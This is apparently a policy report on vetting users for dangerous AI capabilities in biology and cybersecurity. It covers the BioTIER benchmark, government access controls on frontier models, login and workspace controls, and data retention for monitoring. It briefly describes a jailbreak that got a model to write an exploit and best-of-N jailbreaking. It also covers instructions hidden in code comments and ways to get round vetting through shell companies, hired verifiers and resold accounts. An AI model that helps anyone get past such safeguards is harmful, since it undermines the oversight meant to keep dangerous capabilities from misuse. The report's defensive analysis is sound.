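The biosecurity organization SecureBio has tried to draw the line in detail with BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions divided by who should get an answer (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review.

| Set | Contents | Questions | Who should get an answer |
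|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | The narrow part of biology that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, with one exception for biosecurity evaluators |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

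The exception is for biosecurity specialists who need to find out what a model can still do after its developer has added safeguards, and they would need further vetting. Nobody else would get access to the first set, not even a genuine university virologist. Marshall and colleagues would also leave that material out of the model's training data. They reason that the dangerous part is tiny compared with the tens of millions of published biomedical articles, so refusing to provide it would hardly hinder science.

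The benchmark measures refusals on the first two sets and answers on the third. It needs both measures because a model that refused every biology question would look perfectly safe on the first. Marshall and colleagues report that some current models freely give out high-risk information, while others refuse harmless science questions. SecureBio also runs a public tracker of how models change.

This unevenness limits what any single developer's vetting can achieve. Someone whom one developer rejects can take the same question to a more permissive model, or combine partial answers from several models. Marshall and colleagues call this safeguard arbitrage and want developers to adopt a common minimum. Until they do, a developer can claim in a safety case only that its own model won't help an unvetted person, not that the person won't get help.

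Someone testing an access program could run BioTIER twice, once from an ordinary account and once from a verified one. Both accounts should get refusals on the first set of questions and answers on the third, and only the verified account should get answers on the second. If the verified account also gets answers on the first set, the developer has removed more safeguards than it meant to. This test would still miss some problems because BioTIER's questions are direct, while vetted scientists also give models long research tasks in which a hazard can be hard to spot. Another 2026 benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, contains 46 such tasks with hidden hazards and 61 routine ones to catch needless refusals.

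### Tools that anyone can download

Many of the AI tools that biologists use are specialized for predicting or designing proteins and genes. University groups built many of them, and anyone can download them. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose rules for these tools on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. They consulted developers, funders and biosecurity experts in interviews and then at a workshop in September 2025.

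Under the NTI framework, how strictly a developer checks its users depends on two things:

- The risk of the tool. There are four levels. Developers can release level 1 tools, which contribute very little to misuse, openly to everyone. At levels 2, 3 and 4 users must show that they are legitimate, and the requirements get stricter as the risk rises.
- The type of access. A user may get the whole model to download, or only send requests to a copy that the developer hosts. The developer loses control of a downloaded copy for good but can monitor a hosted one, so for hosted access it may apply the lighter user checks of a lower risk level.

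Sharing different parts of a model also carries different risks. The code alone may be enough for a journal's reviewers to judge the work. Code and training data together let a skilled person with enough computing power rebuild the model. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, provide its full abilities immediately.

The second dimension is the framework's most useful idea, because it gives developers a way to serve people who are hard to vet. A researcher at a little-known institute may not be able to prove enough to download a risky tool but could still use a hosted version. Carter and Butchello treat fair access as a principle alongside security, and ask that the criteria be transparent and applied consistently. Hosting a model takes money and monitoring its users takes staff, and a university group may have neither, so they recommend that funders pay for hosting. But the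 lighter checks are justified only if someone reads the logs, and money for computers wouldn't by itself provide the staff to do that.

Google DeepMind already splits access to AlphaFold 3, its protein structure prediction model, but in a different way. Any user can send requests to a hosted version, and those who demonstrate an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. The affiliation check alone decides who gets a copy that Google can no longer monitor. Commercial interests play a part in such arrangements, along with concerns about misuse.

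The framework would also require a large change in habits. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The analysts who made the count assessed 57 leading tools in detail and found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. Of the tools they classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source. Even if a company vets every user of its language model perfectly, the vetting has no effect on these tools, some of which a language model can help people use.

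### Can institutions vouch for their staff?

The "Know Your Scientist" proposal adapts know-your-customer checks to biology and relies on institutions more openly than any of the company programs. Its three tiers are layers of defense rather than levels of permission. Universities and companies vouch for their own researchers, software screens the model's output, and the developer monitors over time for use that doesn't seem to fit the stated research.

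Leaving the first check to employers makes sense because they know more about the people being checked. A university can tell whether a person works in a virology laboratory, whether a committee approved their project and whether their contract has ended. An AI developer would need years to build that knowledge and would inconvenience many scientists in the process.

But an employer mostly vouches for a scientist's affiliation and profession. It usually can't see what she asks the model, and it has no special insight into what she intends. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders bypass verification, authorization and monitoring ("Malicious insiders in approved organizations" covers laboratory cases and the screening of people who work with dangerous pathogens). They also suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask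 more precise questions and can judge the answers. Affiliation checks keep out most novices, but they admit many of the people who could do the most with the model.

Institutions differ in how well they supervise people, and some may themselves be the threat. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A government institute that works on weapons can give its scientists genuine jobs, laboratories and references. The developer therefore has to vet the institution before relying on its references, and the result depends partly on which countries the developer trusts.

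Checks can also exclude legitimate scientists who lack a strong institution behind them. OpenAI's biology programs require an organization, and its special offer for academic laboratories is limited to American universities. Independent researchers have no route comparable to the Defense tier of Anthropic's cyber program, which admits individuals. Excluding these scientists may be reasonable when the harm could be catastrophic, but it shuts them out because of where they work, whatever their intentions.

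Screening and monitoring can catch some of what vouching misses, but both have gaps. Chan and colleagues note that DNA-order screening has relied largely on similarity to known hazards, which AI-designed sequences may not resemble. Screening a model's outputs the same way would have the same weakness. Reviewers who monitor use need to know what normal work looks like in a particular laboratory. The developer has the prompts and the institution knows the project, so neither alone can judge whether an odd request fits. The named overseer in OpenAI's terms could link the developer and the institution, if OpenAI sends that person its alerts.

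The terms also discourage customers from reporting misuse. A customer must report suspected misuse within a day, but OpenAI may then suspend the whole organization without a refund. A laboratory head who notices strange prompts from one student therefore has a reason to deal with it quietly. Developers could promise that an institution that reports promptly will normally lose only the suspect's access. They could also ask the institution to vouch for each person by name and tie that person's access to an approved project and an end date, so that access lapses when the project ends.

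## When governments decide who may be a customer

A developer that decides which institutions to trust is also deciding which countries to trust, and governments have views on that choice. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, then allowed one of the models to return for customers the government had approved. It also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model to a short list of customers.

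### The June order and the block on foreigners

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the strongest models before release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with officials to select those partners.

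The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), officials get no formal right to block a model, but taking part could still become commercially important because banks and hospitals may have more trust in a developer that cooperates with federal testing.

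Ten days later the government turned to export controls, which are compulsory. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

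The directive gave no details of the government's concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic then tested whether eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit, and all of them could. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those of other public models (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

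On June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, so neither now needs an export license. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

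Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. This was probably because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers whom officials could approve, while Fable 5 was open to the public.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. Accounts differ on whether the government had to approve them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved them one by one. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which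 companies got the newest models. A White House official replied that it doesn't give approvals for AI releases.

In a safety case, government approval is some evidence that the customers are trustworthy if officials investigated each one, but almost none if they only received a list of names. Either way, the list named organizations, so it couldn't establish which employees used the model.

OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The preview has ended, and GPT-5.6 Sol is now one of OpenAI's general models.

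### The trusted-partner list

On August 4, officials reviewed a framework for the June order's voluntary scheme at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies. The administration has not published it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the review period, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access.

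It is also unclear who the trusted partners are or whether foreign governments can qualify, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on September 10. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that trusted-partner status still had no established criteria.

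A regional bank that wants to be on the list can't look up whether its size, its ownership or the quality of its security team counts, or whether it can appeal a rejection. The June order directs agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it doesn't make those institutions trusted partners.

A developer may know which customers the government accepted, but without the criteria it can't tell whether officials looked for spies or picked companies that matter to the economy. A safety case should therefore cite the list only as a record of who has access, and include separate evidence that those customers are safe.

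### What a nationality rule asks a developer to check

Nationality is not one of the seven parts of the claim, and the checks for those parts mostly don't reveal it. A passport shows citizenship, but a driver's license, which Anthropic and OpenAI also accept, usually doesn't.

Even a passport may not show whether a customer is allowed to use a restricted model. Under export law, letting a foreigner inside the United States use controlled technology can count as an export to their home country, known as a deemed export. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce letter that ended the block, which uses the term. The ordinary rule exempts lawful permanent residents (green card holders). But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the June directive as covering "any foreign national",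 so it is unclear whether a French engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable 5. A developer applying the ordinary rule would need to see the green card as well as the passport, and someone with both American and another nationality could simply show the American passport.

Checking citizenship is harder for company accounts. If a hospital in Ohio has 300 employees on one account, business verification would confirm that the hospital is American but not which of its staff are, and Anthropic would have an ID for at most the administrator. The hospital knows which of its nurses are on work visas, so Anthropic would have to ask it to sort its staff by citizenship and trust the answer. Some requests come from automated software, which has no nationality, and others come through products whose users the model's developer can't see.

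A developer could do these checks for 75 named testers in a few weeks, but not on a Friday evening for a model that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anyone restricting access to a powerful model should therefore record each user's citizenship and residence status during vetting, if the law allows it, so that a sudden nationality rule doesn't also lock out approved Americans.

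Nationality is also a crude guide to risk. The June rule would have admitted an American criminal and barred the testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It would have stopped a foreign spy who signed up under their own name, but a spy service could recruit an American or use a stolen American identity.

### Government review of the highest cyber tier

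The government has a better-defined role in Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's cyber program. The tier allows at most 25 users per organization, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. But Anthropic doesn't publish which agency takes part, what records the officials search or whether they can veto an applicant.

Officials could add a good deal to a developer's checks. The government has criminal records, immigration files, open investigations and intelligence on companies that work for foreign spies, beyond the public records a developer can search. A hostile state could register a testing firm, hire two certified testers and write a convincing report on an invented job. Every document might satisfy Anthropic, but an intelligence agency might know that the firm's owner ran a similar front company five years ago. Officials can also ask a grid operator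 whether it authorized a test.

The US government knows most about people who have already attracted its attention, so it may have no information about a tester who has never misused access before. It probably knows less about a Danish applicant than an American one, unless Denmark helps. Officials also can't give criminal records to just any company that asks. Congress has passed laws that let nuclear plants get FBI background checks on certain workers, and an AI developer would probably need a similar law.

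Secrecy makes the results harder to use. If officials object on classified grounds, they may be unable to explain why, and an applicant mistaken for a suspect with the same name can't correct the error. If they raise no objection, they may have searched and found nothing, or they may not have searched at all. A developer should at least ask the agency to confirm in writing which people it checked and against which kinds of records, so that the safety case can cite evidence of a search.

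### Laws on identifying customers

The US has also considered requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. Egan and Heim proposed this in 2023. They were concerned that a foreign company barred by export controls from buying advanced AI chips could still rent them over the internet. They wanted the government to make computing providers run KYC checks on customers above a threshold of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. They argued that this is more precise than banning chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time. The threshold was meant to exempt everyone who isn't developing frontier models, and it would have to change as the technology does.

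In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that is broader in one respect, because it has no minimum size for identity checks. Under the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), American cloud providers would have to:

- find out whether each customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons
- collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses
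- verify the foreign customer's identity before opening the account
- keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or was last used
- ensure that foreign resellers do the same
- report certain training runs of large AI models.

A beneficial owner is a person who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. An individual who owns 45 percent of the customer and picks its chief executive would meet this definition but falls outside Anthropic's 50 percent ownership rule.

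The proposal also defines nationality differently from the June directive. It counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a French engineer on a work visa in Ohio would be exempt from the cloud rule, even though the directive barred them from Fable 5. A developer subject to both rules would need to classify the same person differently under each.

The rule is not in force. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not finalized, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The rule would cover rented computers on which customers run software of their own choosing, so it wouldn't apply to ordinary customers of AI models, such as people who send questions to Claude. Its main use for vetting would be to identify foreigners who rent computers to run open-weight models, whose developers have no accounts to check.

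European and British laws on AI have little to do with vetting professional users. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't prescribe customer checks. The voluntary code of practice for these developers lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible measure. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services whose AI tools can generate pornography to use highly effective age checks to keep children out.

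### Who should control access

There is a good case for giving governments some authority over these lists. Unlike developers, officials don't earn money from the customers they approve, and they have information that no company can buy. A shared list could also stop someone Anthropic rejected from getting similar access at OpenAI. Without public authority, voters have no say in who gets the best tools. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

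The strongest objection to the American system is that it lacks such a process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, described the choice of customers in June as "No law. No process. No oversight." She wants a civilian agency to do the work in public. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court while it decided who could use Anthropic's models. Published criteria would make it easier to rule out bad faith, though the court fight doesn't prove any.

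Secrecy may also favor large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Although their models escape the review, some developers of open models told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

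The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, and that independent federally funded research centers assess the models. The NSA could keep its benchmark classified, since publishing it might help people game the test. The criteria for customers should be public, because a water utility needs to know them to apply. A dishonest applicant could study them too, but officials could still keep their intelligence checks secret.

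Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and publication wouldn't change that. Such a regime could slow the release of tools that defenders need, and a later administration could use it to reward its friends. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring written reasons for a rejection, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the agency that made them. Classified evidence would make some appeals difficult, but a judge or an official with a security clearance could review it without showing it to the applicant.

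## Keeping access with the approved people after approval

Developers and governments usually grant approval to an organization. The developer then has to limit the unlocked abilities to the right people in that organization and remove access when someone no longer qualifies. The controls for this are mostly ordinary IT security, and each supports only some of the seven parts of the claim.

| Control | Parts it supports | What can still go wrong |
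|---|---|---|
| Hardware passkey | Exclusive use | The owner lends the key or leaves a laptop unlocked |
| Expiring keys and short-lived credentials | Exclusive use | A thief uses the credential before it expires |
| Named seats | Affiliation, profession | A named person changes jobs and keeps the seat |
| Separate workspaces | Profession, purpose | Someone in the right workspace attacks the wrong target |
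| Company-controlled devices | Affiliation, exclusive use | The company attests to this but doesn't do it |
| Network limits | Purpose, exclusive use | The attacker is already inside the network |

None of these controls supports identity or personal reliability, so they help only if the developer approved the right people to begin with.

### Logins and keys

A passkey replaces a password with a secret stored on a device. At login the website sends a random message, and the device signs it with the secret. The device signs only for the website where the owner created the passkey, so a fake login page can't get a usable signature. On a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone, the secret can't leave the key. A software passkey may sync through a password manager.

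OpenAI introduced its login rule for individual members in stages. From June 1, members using the most permissive models had to turn on stricter account settings but could still use software passkeys, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). A hardware key requirement followed on September 1, though OpenAI later extended the deadline for existing members to October 1.

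The stricter settings switch off passwords and account recovery by email or text message, so a thief who controls a member's email account can't use it to reset the login. A member who loses every key has to enter a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours, and OpenAI's support staff can't shorten the wait. Two days is a long time for someone responding to an attack, so a backup key is worth buying.

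The hardware-key rule may have a gap, because a member needs two login methods and only one has to be a hardware key. OpenAI lets members keep other passkeys for signing in. If the second method is a passkey that syncs through a password manager, a thief who gets into the manager might be able to log in without the hardware key. A safety case that cites the rule should establish whether the synced passkey is enough to reach the unlocked models.

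Companies follow different rules, because the stricter settings aren't available for accounts that a company manages. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI requires single sign-on, so employees log in through their employer's system. OpenAI therefore checks the exact model of a freelancer's key for Daybreak Blue, but relies on the employer's login system for Red, where the models refuse far less. Relying on the employer makes sense because a company can disable a tester's login the day she quits, which ends her access to everything, while a freelancer's hardware key works for as long as she has it. But single sign-on is only as secure as the company's own login, and some companies still use passwords.

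Programs, unlike people, usually log in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic's Defense tier currently accepts only keys that expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random time works for another three and a half days on average, which is enough time to write an exploit. The Defense tier will stop accepting API keys on December 15, 2026, and the two upper tiers already require customers to turn them off.

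Their replacement is workload identity federation, which Anthropic made generally available in June. The customer's own identity system confirms the program's identity, and Anthropic issues a short-lived credential that works only for a defined purpose, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A thief who breaks into the machine that requests these credentials can still get new ones, but only while staying on that machine, where the customer has a chance of noticing.

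### Setting up one approved company

Suppose a payments company with 400 employees wins approval for both Defense Access and Red Team Access. It has 12 penetration testers, 30 other security staff and three administrators, and it uses Claude through the Console, Anthropic's control panel for API customers. An administrator would set it up like this:

1. She checks that she is in the organization named in the application. Approval doesn't carry over to the company's other organizations, and its Claude and Console accounts count as separate ones.
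2. She creates two workspaces, one for each tier. Anthropic doesn't allow the default workspace for this.
3. She adds the 12 testers to the Red Team workspace. The Console counts 15 seats, because every administrator takes one.
4. She switches on Red Team Access for that workspace. It stays inactive because the workspace still allows API keys, so she turns them off and connects the nightly automated tests through workload identity federation.
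5. She does the same for the Defense workspace and checks that the Console lists both as active.
6. A tester asks for an exploit that the tier permits, and someone in marketing makes the same request from an ordinary workspace. The tester should get an answer and the marketer should not.

The second half of step 6 is easy to skip. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests a test much like the first half, using a demonstration exploit that runs only on the tester's own machine. That test confirms that the right people have access, but confirming that the wrong people don't requires a request from one of them to fail.

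Anthropic enforces its seat limits strictly. A company with 70 testers and eight administrators would be three over the limit of 75, and Anthropic would cut off every workspace until the company removed three people. This gives companies a reason to have fewer administrators, which is also useful because any administrator can add people to the workspace.

At OpenAI, the unlocked abilities are off until an administrator turns them on for particular roles or API projects. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, employees who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn them on themselves before making a request, so a tester who is only fixing a spreadsheet script works under the normal safeguards. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen API key won't work from a thief's own computer.

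### Three setup mistakes

The simplest mistake is to leave access on for a whole team. Suppose a software company has 60 people on Anthropic's Team plan, four of whom work in security. When Anthropic approves the company for Defense Access, all 60 get it automatically, and the plan can't limit it to the four. The other 56 work for the company but not in security, so they have the right affiliation but not the right profession. The company could move to an Enterprise plan, where administrators assign access by role, or set up a separate organization for the four and apply through that. OpenAI's customers can make the same mistake by switching on access in the workspace-wide settings, so OpenAI tells them to keep it off there.

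Another mistake is to share a key. Suppose a tester creates an API key for a scanning script and posts it in the team's chat so that colleagues can run the script too. The developer now gets requests from five people under one credential and can't tell them apart. If one of them goes after the wrong target, the logs lead to the person who created the key. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* advises against sharing keys even with trusted coworkers, partly for this reason, and recommends project keys. A project key identifies the project a request came from, but not necessarily who made it.

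The mistake that opens access to the most people is running a customer-facing product from the approved account. If a security company connects its website's chat assistant to the workspace with Red Team Access, anyone who visits the website can ask for exploits. The company's identity, staff and devices still match what it told the developer, and the requests come from an approved workspace, so the developer has no sign of a problem until the requests themselves look suspicious. The company can avoid this by sending customer traffic through another workspace, since the unlocked abilities apply only to workspaces that an administrator assigns.

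### Serving clients

Anthropic sorts the client work that needs its separate approval into three kinds, by how close the client gets to the model.

In a managed service, a firm's staff run the model and clients get only the finished work. The Leeds testing firm would need this kind of service for its dental clinics. Applicants describe the service, give a security contact and name the company officer who signs off. In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a chat assistant that clients can question freely.

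In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By early December it also accepted applications for constrained products, but only for defensive work with data retention switched on. Unconstrained products are still unavailable. OpenAI handles client work through its partner program.

This order is sensible because vetting covers fewer of the people involved with each step. In a managed service, the developer has approved everyone who gives the model instructions. In a constrained product, the developer has not checked the users, so safety depends on how well the product restricts them. Restricting them may be hard. For example, a code scanner has to read the client's code, and a malicious client could hide instructions to the model in a comment. The product would probably still return only a list of flaws, but the developer should test this before approving it. In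 an unconstrained product, the vetted company does little more than resell access to the model.

### Who keeps the data and who reads it

These setup rules limit who can make a request, and monitoring is meant to catch misuse by anyone who gets through. Anthropic requires data retention for almost everyone in the Cyber Verification Program because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. A system that deletes each request after checking it can't count the attempts. Stored traffic can also reveal a stolen login, for example if an account's behavior suddenly changes.

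For its strongest models, including the Mythos models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days. If an attacker spreads a project over several months, the early records could be deleted before the project ends, though Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read a customer's stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, one of a few approved reviewers can open it, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records each access. The reviewer can read the prompts and answers and judge whether the flag was a false alarm. In the hospital example, the reviewer would see the request for an exploit against a patient portal, but would have to ask the testing firm for the contract that permits the attack.

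Some customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the developer keeps none of their data, often because regulations limit who may see it. Anthropic has temporarily exempted some of these customers from its 30-day rule, and they can use the verification program for internal work without retention. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse. Filters that check each request as it arrives still apply.

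Both companies are building systems to monitor these customers without reading their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across requests that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI learns only an alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and may share the content to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's retention rule when OpenAI announced it in August. OpenAI now generally requires the system for API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without retention.

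Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September, after working on it with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. It was not yet generally available in early December. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems analyze it, and flags go directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the system does not require review by Anthropic's employees.

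Whether that is safe depends on who the customer is. If one trader at a large bank misuses the model, the bank's own investigators are better placed to investigate than Anthropic's, because they know what the trader is supposed to be working on. But if the customer is a front company, the flags go to the criminals. OpenAI would at least learn that an alert had occurred and how severe it was. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the company receives a similar signal, though its enforcement systems still cover exempt customers. A developer should probably reserve these arrangements for institutions that regulators already supervise, and keep a five-person testing firm under ordinary retention.

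### Gaps between cloud platforms

Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider, and monitoring can differ between providers. Amazon Bedrock, a service for using models from several developers, doesn't yet support human review of automated flags. Anthropic's program requires that review by default, so on Bedrock it admits only customers who are exempt from retention.

Customers who are willing to have their data stored can't join the program through Bedrock, while those who refuse storage under an exemption can. Exempt customers wouldn't get the standard human review on any platform, so Bedrock meets the program's requirements for them. Customers who want to stay with Amazon can use a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data. On Google's Agent Platform, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region they use.

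OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Bedrock to customers it has approved, but its onboarding guide doesn't cover who reviews flags on Bedrock. A safety case that relies on human review should list every route to the model and confirm that the review happens on each one.

### Losing access

Both companies can take access away, but they recheck technical settings far more often than facts about people. In Anthropic's Console, a workspace that doesn't meet the tier's requirements stays inactive until an administrator fixes it. At OpenAI, an individual who turns off the stricter login settings or removes the last hardware key can lose approval and then has to verify their identity again. A lapsed subscription has the same effect. One member wrote in the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI had removed his access in July 2026 only because his account was no longer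 on an eligible paid plan. Someone who leaves the security profession but keeps paying would probably keep access.

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This covers misconduct but not ordinary changes, such as a tester moving to the sales team. The developer could ask each administrator to confirm the list of seats every three months and suspend anyone left off it. This would take a few minutes for a list of at most 75 names and would provide regular evidence, now lacking, that the approved people still qualify.

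A mass removal at OpenAI also raises doubts about its original approvals. Around August 19, 2026, individual members of Daybreak Blue lost their access. One had been a member for more than a month. OpenAI replied in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. Several wrote that they tried and failed, and one was locked out after three attempts. OpenAI apologized and called the removal its own error, but said reapplying didn't guarantee approval.

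OpenAI said it had corrected a problem in its verification process and removed the affected accounts. It may have lost valid approvals and needed to collect them again, or the process may have approved people who should have failed, some of whom would then have used the less restricted models for weeks. The complaints fit either explanation, since they could have come from eligible members who failed a faulty second check or from ineligible members who failed a sound one.

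Neither company appears to publish how many members it has removed from its cyber program, or why. Anthropic's ban counts cover all its users and don't separate out the vetted ones. OpenAI could settle most of the question for the August removals by publishing how many accounts it removed and how many of their owners passed when they reapplied.

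## How outsiders get in through false, bought or stolen accounts

Someone a developer would turn away can use the account of a customer who passed the checks. There is a busy trade in such accounts, largely because many people in China want Claude and Anthropic doesn't sell it there. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that the buyers include professors, students, hobbyists and tech workers. Most of them probably want cheap help with programming, but a criminal or a spy can buy from the same sellers.

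The table lists the main routes by which part of the claim each one makes false. Sellers often combine them, for example by reselling access through accounts opened by hired strangers.

| Route | Part of the claim it defeats | What the developer sees | Control that raises its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False organization | Affiliation, profession | A registered company with a plausible business | Tracing owners, asking for proof of past work |
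| Hired verifier | Identity | A real person with a real document | Repeat selfies at unannounced times |
| Account sold or shared | Exclusive use | An approved customer logging in | Hardware passkeys, alerts on unusual usage |
| Stolen key | Exclusive use | Requests from a genuine customer's account | Credentials that expire quickly |
| Resale through an intermediary | Exclusive use, purpose | The reseller's server, but not the buyers behind it | Linking accounts to one another, sharing findings with other developers |

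### False organizations

Some resellers register shell companies in the United States, the Middle East or Southeast Asia to get business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). A shell company is legally registered, so it would pass a register check. Large companies can instead use their existing subsidiaries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Ant Financial and ByteDance among the firms that allegedly reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure.

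The number of these companies and the price of setting one up don't seem to be public, but the amount of free credit they could get partly is. According to Okta, which sells login software, Anthropic gives startups between $25,000 and $100,000 in free credit, and Google gives AI startups up to $350,000. A fake startup could therefore pay for its own registration many times over. Okta found a reseller with fewer than 1,000 users that said startup credit let it undercut official prices.

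The best control is to ask for things that take time to acquire, such as a year-old registration and a client who will answer the phone. That would probably deter a reseller who depends on discounts, but an intelligence service can wait a year to meet the requirements.

### Hired verifiers

A hired verifier is a real person who passes an identity check for an account that someone else will use. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, describes ads for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesians, which the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found. The accounts cost 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350), depending on the subscription, and the sellers didn't promise that they would survive a later ban.

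Antipov also recounts a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote. Its author claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometers by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to sit for the check. Nobody has independently confirmed that the trip led to a sale. The ads are better evidence, though they don't prove that the sellers have anything to deliver. Drawing on informal conversations and desk research, Qian writes that agents also recruit people in Africa and Latin America.

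An older and better-documented trade of the same kind grew up around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that registered people by scanning their irises. A black market sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If paying someone to pass a face check costs about as much, that fee is a small part of what a buyer pays for a Claude account, and tiny compared with what a criminal might pay for an account that writes exploits.

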